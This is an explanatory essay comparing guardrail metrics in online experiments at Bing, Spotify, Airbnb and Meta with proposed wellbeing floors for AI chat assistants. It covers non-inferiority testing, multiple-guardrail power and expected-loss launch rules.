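# Guardrail metrics in online experiments as a precedent for wellbeing floors

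## What is a guardrail metric, and why compare it with a wellbeing floor?

A guardrail metric is a quantity that a company monitors while testing a change to a product, and that the change must not worsen by more than a stated amount, however much it helps the company's main aim. The term is used in online experimentation, in which firms try new versions of a website or app on a random share of users before releasing them to everyone. Airbnb, Google, Microsoft, Netflix and many others run thousands to tens of thousands of these experiments a year, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2020 textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, who worked at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn.

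Similarly, a wellbeing floor is a minimum level of user wellbeing that a system must maintain while it pursues another goal. The idea is relevant to AI chat assistants because people now ask them about relationships, hard decisions and long-term plans. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that in such conversations, the answer a user wants to hear often differs from the one that serves them best. Guardrails have been used for years with real users and money at stake, so they are a natural source of evidence about floors.

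### From random assignment to launch decision

In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening ad headlines by joining the title to the line of text beneath it. More than six months later, a developer coded the idea and started an A/B test. Bing's software split users at random into a treatment group, which saw the long headlines, and a control group, which saw the old ones. In a test like this, each user stays in the same group from visit to visit. The software logs what users do and computes each metric, such as ad revenue per user, separately for the two groups. Because the split is random, holidays, news and competitors' moves affect both groups about equally. The company then uses a statistical test to check whether a metric differs between the groups by more than chance would explain. If it does, the change being tested is the likely cause.

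The last step is to decide whether to release the change to all users or drop it. Bing's long headlines raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu report no significant harm to key user-experience measures.

In that test, revenue was the primary metric, the quantity a change is meant to improve (Spotify calls it a success metric), and the user-experience measures were guardrails. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but use only a handful to decide on a launch. Its standard example of a guardrail is page load time. Almost any new feature makes a page slightly heavier and therefore slower, so a rule against all slowing would block nearly everything. Microsoft expects small slowdowns but generally refuses large ones. To define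 "small" exactly, a company can set the largest tolerable loss in advance, which is called the non-inferiority margin.

Guardrails often protect one part of a business from another. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules Spotify uses and gives the example of a change meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, in case the extra music just replaces podcasts. The paper compares this to a drug trial, where researchers separately measure whether the drug works and whether it is safe.

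In practice, companies often apply guardrails less strictly than the definition suggests, using a failure to prompt a human decision. When a guardrail metric falls, according to Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, the team decides whether the gain elsewhere is worth the loss. At Airbnb, a failed guardrail sends the proposal to the affected teams for review, as InfoQ's *Airbnb* reports, and those teams can still approve it.

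### Why one metric is not enough

A bug at Bing showed how badly a primary metric can mislead. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a conference paper that shares its main title with the later textbook, describes an experiment in which the bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%, more than twice the gain from the long headlines. Bing's executives judged progress by the company's share of all searches and by revenue, so the broken version counted as a large success on both.

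People who did not find what they wanted searched again. The ads had not got worse, so they now compared well with the results around them and drew more clicks. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money for a while, until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure they broke the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

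A session here is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users can't be used to judge a test, because the company sets the size of the groups. Queries per session is ambiguous, since it may rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up. The Bing team therefore chose sessions per user as the primary metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. The team still welcomed higher revenue if it did not come at the expense of sessions per user, a condition that was effectively a guardrail.

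Anyone who looked at the results page could have seen that something was wrong. A company needs the second metric to catch subtler faults that have the same effect on revenue.

Some firms prefer to combine everything into a single score, the overall evaluation criterion (OEC). It must be measurable within the few weeks of a test, and the company must believe that it drives long-term success. Bing's OEC weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other components, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend a single score of this kind where a company can agree on one. Schultzberg and colleagues are less keen, because an OEC takes long research and wide agreement inside the firm, a large company may be too varied for one score, and experimenters find it hard to interpret changes in a complicated formula. They add that an OEC usually defines success and leaves out many of the things that should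 not get worse.

### Three ways to treat wellbeing

The choice between a combined score and a guardrail returns when the quantity at stake is wellbeing. Let P be the primary metric and W the wellbeing of users, and suppose for the moment that a company could measure W directly. It could then choose among versions of its product in three ways:

- maximize W;
- maximize P + λW, where the weight λ fixes how much P one unit of wellbeing is worth;
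- maximize P subject to W ≥ b, where b is the floor.

The choice of rule often makes no difference, because one version is better on both counts. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) models an AI firm that competes with a human question-and-answer forum. In one example, the firm doesn't answer questions on a new topic for the first four of ten rounds. Users go to the forum instead, and their discussions become training data. The firm's revenue ends up roughly 5% higher, and users' welfare about 8% higher, than if it had answered everyone from the start. Welfare here means the usefulness of answers, which is much narrower than wellbeing. The choice of rule matters in other cases of the model, where one quantity rises and the other falls.

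Some invented numbers show how. A company has a current product and three candidates to replace it:

| Version | P | W | P + W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current product | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Candidate 1 | 130 | 38 | 168 |
| Candidate 2 | 112 | 46 | 158 |
| Candidate 3 | 96 | 58 | 154 |

If the company maximizes W, it launches candidate 3. It would do the same if candidate 3 cut P to 10, because under this rule any gain in wellbeing, however small, justifies any loss of P.

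With a weighted sum and λ = 1, it launches candidate 1 because the 30-point gain in P outweighs the 12-point loss of wellbeing. Under this rule, a large enough gain in P can outweigh any loss of wellbeing.

With a floor at b = 45, the company launches candidate 2. The floor rules out candidate 1, and would do so however high its P was. But above 45 the rule gives wellbeing no weight, so the company can give up 4 points of wellbeing for 12 points of P. A firm that follows the rule exactly will tend to reduce wellbeing toward the floor whenever doing so raises P.

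The right weight can sometimes turn the sum into a floor, but in this example no weight leads to candidate 2. The company launches candidate 1 for any λ below 1.7 and candidate 3 for any λ above it. Engineers have seen a similar jump in reinforcement learning, the training of software by reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization (2017)* compared fixed penalties with an explicit limit on a simulated robot task. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained robot maximized reward but incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided costs but never earned any reward. The method with an explicit limit adjusted the weight during training and reached the trade-off the researchers wanted. A later paper on the same problem, *CSPO (2026)*, explains part of the difficulty by showing that a smooth penalty for breaking a limit typically matches the true limit only as its weight goes to infinity.

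A floor requires someone to choose b in advance. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games (2025)*, which studies recommender systems whose users may have reason to lie about their preferences, describes the need to fix such bounds beforehand as an important drawback and uses a weighted sum instead. If b is too low, the floor has no effect, and if it is higher than any version can reach, the problem has no solution. Even when a solution exists, a strict floor can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In the model of *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior (2026)*, a recommender discards every activity whose expected welfare for the user is below a threshold and ranks the rest by engagement, meaning how likely people are to take them up. As the threshold rises, the average benefit to users first grows, then shrinks because the filter more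 often leaves nothing to recommend.

Proposals for assistants do not always fit one formula. The proposal by Anderson and colleagues is closest to maximizing W. They want AI providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for users' long-term wellbeing, though they accept short-term preference as the target for coding or summarizing. They also want that mode to have explicit bounds on unjustified agreement, encouragement to escalate and manipulation. These bounds limit specific behaviours but do not set a minimum level of wellbeing.

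### A floor on the level, a guardrail on the change

So far the comparison has passed over a difference that matters a good deal. A floor limits the level of wellbeing:

W(new) ≥ b

A guardrail limits the fall from the product that users already have. With a margin m, the condition that Schultzberg and colleagues set out for guardrail metrics becomes:

W(new) − W(current) > −m

In the table above, a guardrail with a margin of 2 points is stricter than the floor. It rules out candidate 2 as well as candidate 1, since wellbeing must stay above 48. Candidate 3 passes, but it lowers P, so the company has no reason of its own to launch it and keeps the current product.

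Now suppose that the current product is bad for people and W is 20. A new version at 19 passes the guardrail. A company can respect every guardrail it has and still sell a harmful product, because the guardrail only compares new versions with the current one. The product would fail a floor of 45 even if nobody had proposed a change to it. Ten launches that each lower W by one point would also all pass the guardrail, yet together they would lower it by ten, because each worse version becomes the control for the next. The company could prevent this decline by comparing every version with one fixed past product, but any harm already in that product would still pass.

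Firms limit changes largely for practical reasons. An A/B test measures differences well because whatever affects both groups cancels out, including any harm the two versions have in common. To learn the level, a company would need a comparison with people who do not use the product, or a scale on which some score counts as too low. Psychologists have scales for how people judge their lives, and Anderson and colleagues suggest two of them, the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for studies of assistants, but neither shows where b should lie.

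### Wellbeing and its proxies

The formulas also assumed that a company can observe W. Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing as how much an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, rather than how the person feels in the moment. The two can conflict. Training may be painful for an athlete but leave them better off, and someone may enjoy an evening of snacks and social media but consider it a bad habit. The outcomes that matter, such as less regret or better relationships, may appear weeks after the conversation, when the company is no longer measuring.

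The company instead uses proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the one it cares about. It can survey users, though a survey taken straight after a conversation may reflect how much they enjoyed being agreed with. It can count complaints and uninstalls, which Spotify lists among common guardrails, but many people who are worse off never complain. Bing relied on return visits, which makes sense for a search engine because people come with a task and come back if the last one went well. But for a product that people can grow dependent on, more visits may be a sign of harm.

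Any real rule about wellbeing is therefore a rule about a proxy, and the case for floors depends on what happens to a proxy when teams are judged by it. A company that maximizes a proxy rewards every change that raises it, including changes that help nobody. Facebook did this from 2018, when it ranked its feed to increase a weighted count of comments, reshares and similar acts that was meant to represent meaningful contact. A company that only forbids the proxy to fall gives its teams less reason to inflate it, so the gap between proxy and wellbeing may stay smaller. This protection is partial at best. Once the limit begins to block profitable changes, teams have a motive to look for changes that hold the proxy steady while wellbeing falls, and a proxy that doesn't register a harm will miss it whether it is used as a limit or a target. Only evidence can show whether limiting a proxy's fall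 works better than maximizing it.

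## How does a company decide that a guardrail has been breached?

An A/B test only estimates how a change affects a guardrail metric, because two random groups of users differ a little even when both see the same product. Suppose an online shop tests a new page with purchases per visitor as the guardrail, and the metric is 0.2% lower in the treatment group than in the control group. The new page may have put people off, or the treatment group may have happened to include a few more people who were never going to buy anything.

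The standard error measures this uncertainty. It is roughly how far the estimate would move if the shop repeated the test on new users. It shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so a company needs four times as many users to halve it. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, and over many tests 95% of such intervals contain the true effect. In the shop example, from Spotify's guardrail tutorial *Lesson 1*, the interval runs from −0.7% to 0.3%. The data therefore fit a small gain, no effect, or a loss three times as large as the estimate.

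Whether the shop should treat this as a breach depends on which of two statistical tests it uses.

### Showing harm and ruling it out

Let δ be the true effect of the change on the guardrail metric, where a negative δ means the change lowers the metric, and let m be the non-inferiority margin. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the company rejects only if there is strong evidence against it.

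| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative | The change passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferiority | δ ≥ 0 | δ < 0 | the company cannot establish the alternative |
| Non-inferiority | δ ≤ −m | δ > −m | the company can establish the alternative |

With an inferiority test, the company assumes that the change is harmless and launches it unless the data show a fall, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to stop the launch. A non-inferiority test moves that burden to the team that wants to launch. Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019), a post on the clothing retailer's engineering blog, describes this as reversing the usual set-up, because the company presumes that the new version is worse until it can demonstrate otherwise. In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg distinguishes not finding evidence of harm from finding evidence of no harm,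 where "no harm" means none beyond the margin.

In the shop example, the interval contains zero, so the data do not show a fall and the new page passes the inferiority test. With a margin of 1%, it also passes the non-inferiority test, since the bottom of the interval, −0.7%, is above −1%. With a margin of 0.5%, it would pass only the inferiority test, because the shop couldn't rule out a fall larger than it was willing to accept.

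Failing a non-inferiority test doesn't prove harm either. If the interval is very wide, the company probably tested too few users. *Non-inferiority testing* (2021), an online guide, suggests running the test again with a larger sample. It also warns against choosing a new hypothesis after seeing the result, because the stated error rates hold only for the planned test.

Some teams still use inferiority tests for guardrails because they are easy to set up, with no margin to choose and no extra users needed. A team that has never tracked a metric also has little idea how much it normally varies, so any margin would be a guess. Schultzberg says that teams at Spotify commonly start with inferiority tests, and that almost all of them move to non-inferiority tests within a year.

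The choice between an inferiority test and a non-inferiority test would matter a great deal for wellbeing, which is hard to measure precisely. If a company measures it with a survey that one user in a hundred answers, the standard error is ten times what it would be if everyone answered. This noise makes harmful changes more likely to pass an inferiority test, because the company can rarely show that wellbeing fell, while under a non-inferiority test it blocks changes, including many harmless ones.

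### Spotify's rule

Spotify uses both tests at once. Schultzberg and colleagues describe its rule, which sorts metrics into four types. A change is recommended for launch only if it meets the condition for every type. Spotify built the first version of its current decision software in early 2020. Before that, teams analysed experiments by hand and had no common approach.

| Metric type | Example | Condition for launch |
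|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one success metric significantly improves |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test |
| Deterioration | Share of users whose app crashes | No metric shows a significant worsening |
| Quality | Sample ratio mismatch | No check finds a fault in the experiment |

The quality checks test the experiment rather than the product. One is for a sample ratio mismatch, such as one group turning out much larger than the other when the company planned an even split. A bug may have dropped some users from the data, and the comparison is no longer fair. Another check is for differences between the groups that existed before anyone saw the change.

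Spotify adds a few critical business metrics to every experiment as deterioration metrics. These need no margin, so experimenters have less work. Schultzberg and colleagues admit that this is a compromise, because failing to show harm is not, strictly speaking, evidence that the metric is safe. They defend it as a way to catch large falls in a metric without slowing product development too much.

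Success metrics and guardrails also count as deterioration metrics, so every guardrail has to pass both tests. Schultzberg and colleagues give the practical reason that experimenters find it difficult to choose their own margins and will set some too wide. If a team sets a margin of 5% and the true fall is 2%, a large experiment will easily rule out a 5% fall, so the guardrail passes the first test. The experiment will also show clearly that the metric has fallen, so the guardrail fails the second test and the change is stopped.

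This means the margin allows less deterioration than its definition suggests. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?*, a glossary entry, gives the example of a 50-millisecond margin on app start time. A smaller slowdown passes the guardrail, according to the entry, even if it is statistically significant. Yet the tutorial with the shop example describes a metric that has clearly fallen, though by less than the margin, and concludes that the feature is not safe to launch. Both statements can be true because passing the non-inferiority test is only one of the conditions for recommending a launch. But a team that read only the glossary would expect the software to recommend launching in cases where it won't.

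### Why several guardrails need a larger test

Companies that run many statistical tests usually have to correct for chance results. If a team tracks 20 success metrics and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, at least one will probably look better even when the change does nothing. Spotify's rule requires only one success metric to improve, so each additional metric raises the chance of launching a useless change. Spotify therefore divides the 5% by the number of success metrics.

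Guardrails need no such correction. A false positive here means clearing a change that does as much damage as the margin or more. If a change lowers podcast minutes by exactly the margin, the non-inferiority test on podcast minutes will wrongly clear it at most 5% of the time. If the team adds a second guardrail, the change has to pass both tests, so the risk of wrongly launching it can only go down.

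What goes up is the risk of blocking a harmless change. The power of a guardrail test is the probability that it clears a change with no true effect on the metric. A common target is 80%. If a company has five independent guardrails with 80% power each, the probability that a harmless change passes all of them is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

With ten guardrails, the chance that all of them pass is 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments in each of several settings, with five success metrics and five guardrails. When the guardrails were independent, all five passed 33% of the time, as the calculation predicts. When the guardrails were almost perfectly correlated, they tended to pass or fail together, and all five passed about 77% of the time. The researchers also simulated changes that improved the success metrics and did no damage. With independent metrics and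 no correction, only 26% of these changes met the full rule for launch.

Their remedy is to give each test more power. Let β be the risk of wrongly blocking a good change that the company accepts for the decision as a whole, and let G be the number of guardrails. Each test then gets a risk of

β / (G + 1)

The extra 1 is for the success metrics. With β at 20% and five guardrails, each test may wrongly fail 3.3% of the time, so it needs 96.7% power. If the guardrails are independent, a good change then passes all five about 84% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a version with a further small correction for the deterioration and quality tests, and 86% of the good changes launched in the independent case.

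Raising power from 80% to 96.7% with the same margin takes about twice as many users. A company can avoid the increase by widening its margins, but then it accepts more harm.

The correction adds users mainly to help product teams, whose good ideas would otherwise fail by bad luck. In the paper, the power of a guardrail test is its chance of clearing a harmless change, and the 5% limit on wrong approvals protects against harm. Spotify's glossary entry on guardrails can mislead readers on this point, because it describes the extra users as maintaining the power to detect regressions.

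The sample size a metric requires also affects whether it becomes a guardrail. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to include a metric when it would make the required sample too large. Some then look at the metric anyway when deciding whether to launch, so it influences the decision without any control over the risk of error. A wellbeing survey could easily be treated this way, since few users answer surveys and the answers vary a lot.

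### Airbnb's three checks

Airbnb relies more on the estimate itself. According to InfoQ, its system applies three checks, and the affected teams review any experiment that fails at least one.

The impact check compares the estimated effect with an escalation threshold, t. If t is 1%, an estimated fall of more than 1% triggers a review. A small test can easily pass this check by luck, so the power check requires the standard error to be less than a set fraction of t, for example 0.8 t. The third check, which Airbnb calls "stat sig negative", flags any statistically significant fall, however small. Airbnb can use it for sensitive metrics such as revenue, where even a tiny fall may cost a lot of money.

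The threshold t gives weaker protection than the non-inferiority margin it resembles. If a change's true effect is to lower a metric by exactly t, the estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, so the change passes the impact check half the time. It would pass a non-inferiority test with the same margin at most 5% of the time. When the standard error is at the limit of 0.8t, even a change that lowers the metric by 2t has about an 11% chance of passing the impact check. At that level of precision, the check would also flag about 11% of harmless changes.

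In return, Airbnb can run much smaller tests. A single non-inferiority test with 80% power needs a standard error of about 0.4 times the margin. Airbnb's example allows 0.8 times the margin, which requires only about a quarter as many users. Since a flag leads only to a review, some false alarms and missed breaches may be tolerable. Airbnb could choose a fraction below 0.8, but each experiment would then have to run longer, which would slow development.

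The threshold can also depend on how many people take part. An experiment on a small share of users collects data slowly, so Airbnb can set a higher t for it so that it finishes in about the same time as larger ones. This makes sense for revenue, because a loss among a few users costs the company little. It is harder to justify for wellbeing, because a person who ends up worse off is harmed just as much when the experiment is small.

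### Expected loss at Meta

Spotify requires at least one success metric to improve, but many changes aren't meant to improve any. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, calls these neutral launches. For example, a company may move to a new codebase or reduce the computing power a feature uses, to lower costs or make maintenance easier, and hope that users won't notice. The researchers expect such changes to make up a growing share of experiments as software gets cheaper to build.

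Most experimentation platforms reportedly treat a neutral launch as safe if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. For a change that might do harm, this is in effect an inferiority test, which flags the change only if the data show a clear fall. Suppose a change really lowers a metric by 1%. If the standard error is 0.2%, the 95% interval will almost always lie entirely below zero and the company will catch the problem. If the standard error is 1%, it will catch the problem only about 17% of the time. A team that wants to launch is therefore better off with a small, imprecise test. When a company has a great deal of data, the rule also blocks changes that lower a metric by too little to matter.

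Alcain and colleagues consider the non-inferiority test the most rigorous of the standard alternatives. But acceptable margins are usually small, so the test needs very large samples, and they say practitioners often abandon it for the simpler rule.

They propose a measure called expected Bayesian loss. It is the fall in the metric that a company should expect on average if it launches the change, counting any rise as zero:

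expected loss = E[max(0, −δ)] = (probability of a fall) × (average size of the fall, if there is one)

For example, if there is a 20% chance that the metric falls, and the fall would average 3%, the expected loss is 0.6%, or 60 basis points. Rises count as zero, so the chance that the change improves the metric doesn't offset the chance of a fall.

To work this out from an ordinary A/B test, the method treats the true effect as normally distributed around the estimate, with a spread equal to the standard error. This amounts to having no prior view about which effects are likely. With d for the estimate and s for the standard error, the formula becomes

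expected loss = s · φ(d/s) − d · Φ(−d/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. If the estimate is zero, the second term disappears and the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error. Doubling the standard error then doubles the expected loss, so a team no longer benefits from running a noisy test.

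The company sets two thresholds. It blocks a change if the expected loss is above the higher one, sends it to reviewers if the loss is between the two, and launches it if the loss is below both.

Alcain and colleagues tried this on 17 past experiments, in which a committee of experts had launched 14 changes and blocked three. A blocking threshold of 100 basis points reproduced all 17 decisions, and the researchers set the lower threshold at 30 after further discussion with the experts. Because they had chosen the blocking threshold to fit these same experiments, they also left out each experiment in turn and predicted its decision from the rest. The predictions matched the committee's decisions for all 14 launches and two of the three blocked changes.

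The trial is small, and it measures agreement with experts rather than harm. The researchers acknowledge that neutral launches have no objective ground truth. Their results also don't show that expected loss works better than a simpler score, the probability that the change lowers the metric at all. A cut-off of 80% on that probability did exactly as well, because the 17 experiments had similar standard errors and the two scores ranked them alike. The argument for expected loss is that the two scores would rank experiments differently if some were much noisier than others.

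The thresholds also stop harmless changes. When a change has no true effect, the calculated probability of a fall is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so an 80% cut-off blocks one such change in five. The lower threshold corresponded to a probability of 40%, so another two in five would go to review, and only the remaining two would launch automatically. If all 17 changes had been harmless, the rule would still have blocked about three, which is the number that were blocked. The experts may well have had good reasons to block those three, but agreement with their decisions doesn't show whether the changes would have hurt anyone.

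Expected loss also covers only the metric. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) examined a related rule, which ends a test once the expected loss is low enough, in simulations where 70% of changes had no effect. The rule did best when there was no penalty for launching a useless change. When each launch carried a penalty of about 2% of the typical real effect, a stricter rule did better. Neutral launches also have benefits outside the metric, which Alcain and colleagues want reviewers to weigh against the expected loss.

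### One example under every rule

Suppose the online shop tests three changes, A, B and C, with purchases per visitor as the guardrail and a margin of 1%. Airbnb's threshold t is also 1%, and the expected-loss thresholds are Meta's 100 and 30 basis points. The table uses 95% intervals and assumes that the changes meet all other conditions. One-sided tests at the 5% level give the same verdicts.

| | Change A | Change B | Change C |
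|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | −0.3% | −0.3% | −0.4% |
| Standard error | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 95% interval | −0.69% to 0.09% | −1.48% to 0.88% | −0.60% to −0.20% |
| Inferiority test ("contains zero") | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Non-inferiority test | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Spotify's rule (both tests) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Airbnb's impact and power checks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Airbnb's significant-negative check | Pass | Pass | Flag |
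| Expected loss (basis points) | 31: review | 42: review | 40: review |

A and B have the same estimate, but B's is much less precise. The inferiority test passes B even though the true fall could well be more than 1%. The non-inferiority test does not pass B, for that reason. Airbnb's checks pass B because its standard error of 0.6% is below the 0.8% limit.

Change C is the most certain to do harm, so it fails the inferiority test. It passes the non-inferiority test because the harm is almost certainly smaller than the shop said it would tolerate. C fails under Spotify's rule even though the harm is almost certainly within that margin. At Airbnb, the result depends on whether the company considers purchases sensitive enough to apply its third check.

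The three changes fare most alike under expected loss. All go to review, A only just, and none comes close to the blocking threshold. B and C have nearly the same score for different reasons. B has a 69% chance of lowering purchases, by about 0.6% on average if it does, while C is almost certain to lower them, but by only about 0.4%. A company that cares only about average losses can treat B and C as equivalent, but one that wants to avoid a large fall should worry more about B.

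The simpler score, the probability of any fall, gives a different order. It is 93% for A, 69% for B and nearly 100% for C, so an 80% cut-off would block A and C and send B, the least certain of the three, to review. Alcain and colleagues had this kind of disagreement in mind, but their 17 experiments were too similar to produce it.

The expected losses in the table don't account for the 1% margin, because the formula counts every fall in full. Alcain and colleagues also offer a version that counts only the part of a fall beyond what the company tolerates. By that measure, B has an expected loss of about 4 basis points, and A and C have practically none. All three would launch if the thresholds stayed the same, so a company that switched to this version would need much lower ones.

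The shop could also keep testing. Suppose the estimate stays at −0.3% while the standard error shrinks as more users join. With a standard error above about 0.36%, the change fails Spotify's rule because the shop can't rule out a 1% fall in purchases. Between 0.36% and 0.15%, the change passes. Below 0.15%, it fails again because the shop can now show that purchases have fallen. (Spotify's corrections for multiple tests shift these limits somewhat.) The same small loss can pass or fail depending on how many people took part, which is awkward for a rule meant to reflect how much harm a company accepts.

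### Who sets the margin, and who may override it

A company has to decide for itself how large a fall in a guardrail metric is acceptable, because statistics can't determine this. Spotify calls this margin a product decision and tells teams to consider how important the guardrail is compared with the success metric. A team working on revenue might accept a small dip in engagement, while a team working on search might accept no loss of relevance. Scale also matters, since half a percentage point means little for a metric that averages 80% and a lot for one that averages 2%. Finally, the margin has to be wide enough for the experiment to test, regardless of how much harm users can bear. A company with few users or a noisy metric therefore has to tolerate more harm or give up on proving that a change is safe.

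*Non-inferiority testing* recommends basing the margin on the cost or value of the change. A team can run a short trial to learn how much traffic it will get, but it shouldn't use the early results to choose the margin, because people who have already seen a fall of 0.8% may set the margin at 1% so that the change passes. Spotify reduces this risk by letting teams fix margins for a whole area of the product, such as the home screen, so that every experiment there uses the same ones. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, adds that some guardrails are mandatory across the platform and others for a particular area, and that the software checks them automatically.

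Alcain and colleagues suggest more central control, with a governance board that sets the tolerated fall and the blocking threshold for the whole company. When a change affects several guardrails, the board could judge it by the worst expected loss among them, which the researchers recommend for essentials such as server errors, or add the losses together with fixed weights. In *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), companies also put weights on their metrics, then compare the expected loss from launching with that from rolling back. A company that doesn't want to launch anything that damages a particular metric can give that metric a very large weight, but the rule is still a weighted sum and not a floor.

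Spotify's software only makes a recommendation, and Schultzberg and colleagues accept that the rule won't suit every decision, such as one that depends on outside factors the experiment can't capture. When the success metric rises and a guardrail falls, Rydberg calls the launch "a judgment call". He wants the team to find out how large the fall is, whether it lasts, and whether the guardrail is causally connected to what users value or is only a proxy that might not matter. These questions are sensible, but they also give a team that badly wants to launch several ways to explain away a bad result, so he insists that teams define their guardrails before the experiment.

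Some companies write the exceptions into the rule. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, in which AI agents propose and test changes to recommendations. A severe fall in a guardrail metric blocks a change outright, while a moderate one sends it to human reviewers, who can approve it if its benefit is large enough to justify the damage. The system also combines several business goals into a single score, so that a fall in one indicator doesn't automatically veto a change. For moderate harm, the system is close to maximizing a weighted sum, and only the block on severe falls works like a floor.

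NetEase, a Chinese games company, has a stricter rule for its gaming-community app. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes software that rejects a candidate change if it violates a limit on a protected metric, however well it scores on the main objective. According to the paper, this copies the veto in the company's human launch reviews. The software applies its limits to offline tests, before any user has seen the change. Engineers then choose which candidates go into an A/B test, and people make the final decision about a full launch.

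In all of these procedures, company employees set the limits and decide whether to waive them. That is reasonable when the guardrail protects the company's own revenue or another team's product, since those who approve the loss also bear it. Users would bear a loss of wellbeing, but they take no part in the review. A wellbeing floor with Kuaishou's exception for moderate harm would let a company knowingly make its users somewhat worse off whenever it judged the gain large enough.

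## How often do guardrails stop a launch, and was the harm to users?

InfoQ reported in January 2021 that Airbnb's guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month and that the company stopped about five of them after review. Spotify says it rolls back 42% of all its experiments and runs more than 10,000 a year, which would mean over 4,000 rollbacks a year, compared with about 60 stopped experiments at Airbnb. The companies differ in size and habits, but a seventyfold gap suggests they are counting different things.

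### Five a month at Airbnb

The Airbnb numbers come from Tatiana Xifara, a data scientist at the company, who was explaining its own system. They don't include the total number of experiments. *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained*, by PostHog, which sells testing software, puts the total at "thousands of experiments" a month. An earlier Airbnb post said about 500 experiments were running at once. If each of those lasted a month, Airbnb flagged 5% of its experiments and stopped 1%. If it ran 2,000 experiments a month, it flagged just over 1% and stopped 0.25%.

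Some of the flags must have been false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a harmless change has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall in any one metric, and the same chance of showing a significant rise. A single guardrail would therefore show 12 or 13 false falls among 500 harmless experiments and 50 among 2,000, which is twice as many as Airbnb flagged with all its guardrails together. So either Airbnb ran fewer experiments than PostHog believes, or it applied its strictest check, which flags any significant fall, to only some of them.

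Reviewers let about four in five flagged changes go ahead. They may have recognized false alarms, or they may have seen real damage and decided the gain was worth it. The count doesn't separate the two, though the difference matters a lot to users.

Airbnb also has an automatic system that acts much earlier. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes how the system shows a new version to more and more users during the first 24 hours. It shuts the experiment down if a metric falls by more than 20% and the fall is very unlikely to be chance. In its first year as the default, teams used it for over 85% of experiment starts, and it helped prevent "dozens of incidents". Such a large fall within a day is probably caused by a bug or a wrong setting. Lin and colleagues describe the benefit as less damage to Airbnb's business and less engineering time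 spent on repairs.

### Spotify's 42%

In its glossary entry on guardrail metrics, updated in July 2026, Spotify attributes the 42% to regressions that guardrails detected. But at the end of the entry, it says the figure includes experiments in which the success metric didn't improve, which a company without guardrails would also have had reason to drop. Rydberg, whose article has the number in its title, also counts changes that "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else that mattered", as well as changes whose effect was real but too small to justify the extra complexity. He calls guardrails the mechanism behind most rollbacks. Taken literally, this means that guardrails led to the rollback of between 21% and 42% of experiments.

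Other sources omit this qualification. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (May 2026) says teams roll back about 42% of "launched experiments", probably meaning experiments that have started, to prevent regressions in secondary metrics. Rydberg (2026), in *The Real ROI of Experimentation*, says each of these rollbacks kept a regression from reaching 750 million users. Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* goes further, concluding that nearly half of the changes that improve their target also cause harm.

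This last claim can be compared with Spotify's win rate. *Beyond Winning* (September 2025) defines a win as an experiment in which at least one success metric improves significantly and no metric, guardrails included, shows a regression. In the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, roughly 12% are wins. If guardrails stopped 42% of the changes that improved their target, those wins are the remaining 58%. About 21% of experiments would then have improved their target, and guardrails would have stopped the launch in about 9% of all experiments, which is still substantial but less than a quarter of the advertised 42%.

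*Beyond Winning* also gives a learning rate of about 64%. This is the share of experiments that ran correctly and gave the team a clear basis for a decision, by finding a win, detecting a regression, or finding no effect with enough users to test every metric properly. Wins were 12% of experiments, so detected regressions were at most about 52%.

The remaining 36% of experiments taught the teams too little to count as learning. Some had faulty set-ups, some ended early, and others had too few users. Spotify's count is strict: one imprecise metric disqualifies an experiment with a neutral result, and each restart counts separately. Learning rates range from 16% to 76% across teams. These uninformative experiments are the main concern for anyone worried about harm, because a test too small to show a benefit is usually too small to rule out damage. The learning rate doesn't show how many of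 the changes reached users anyway.

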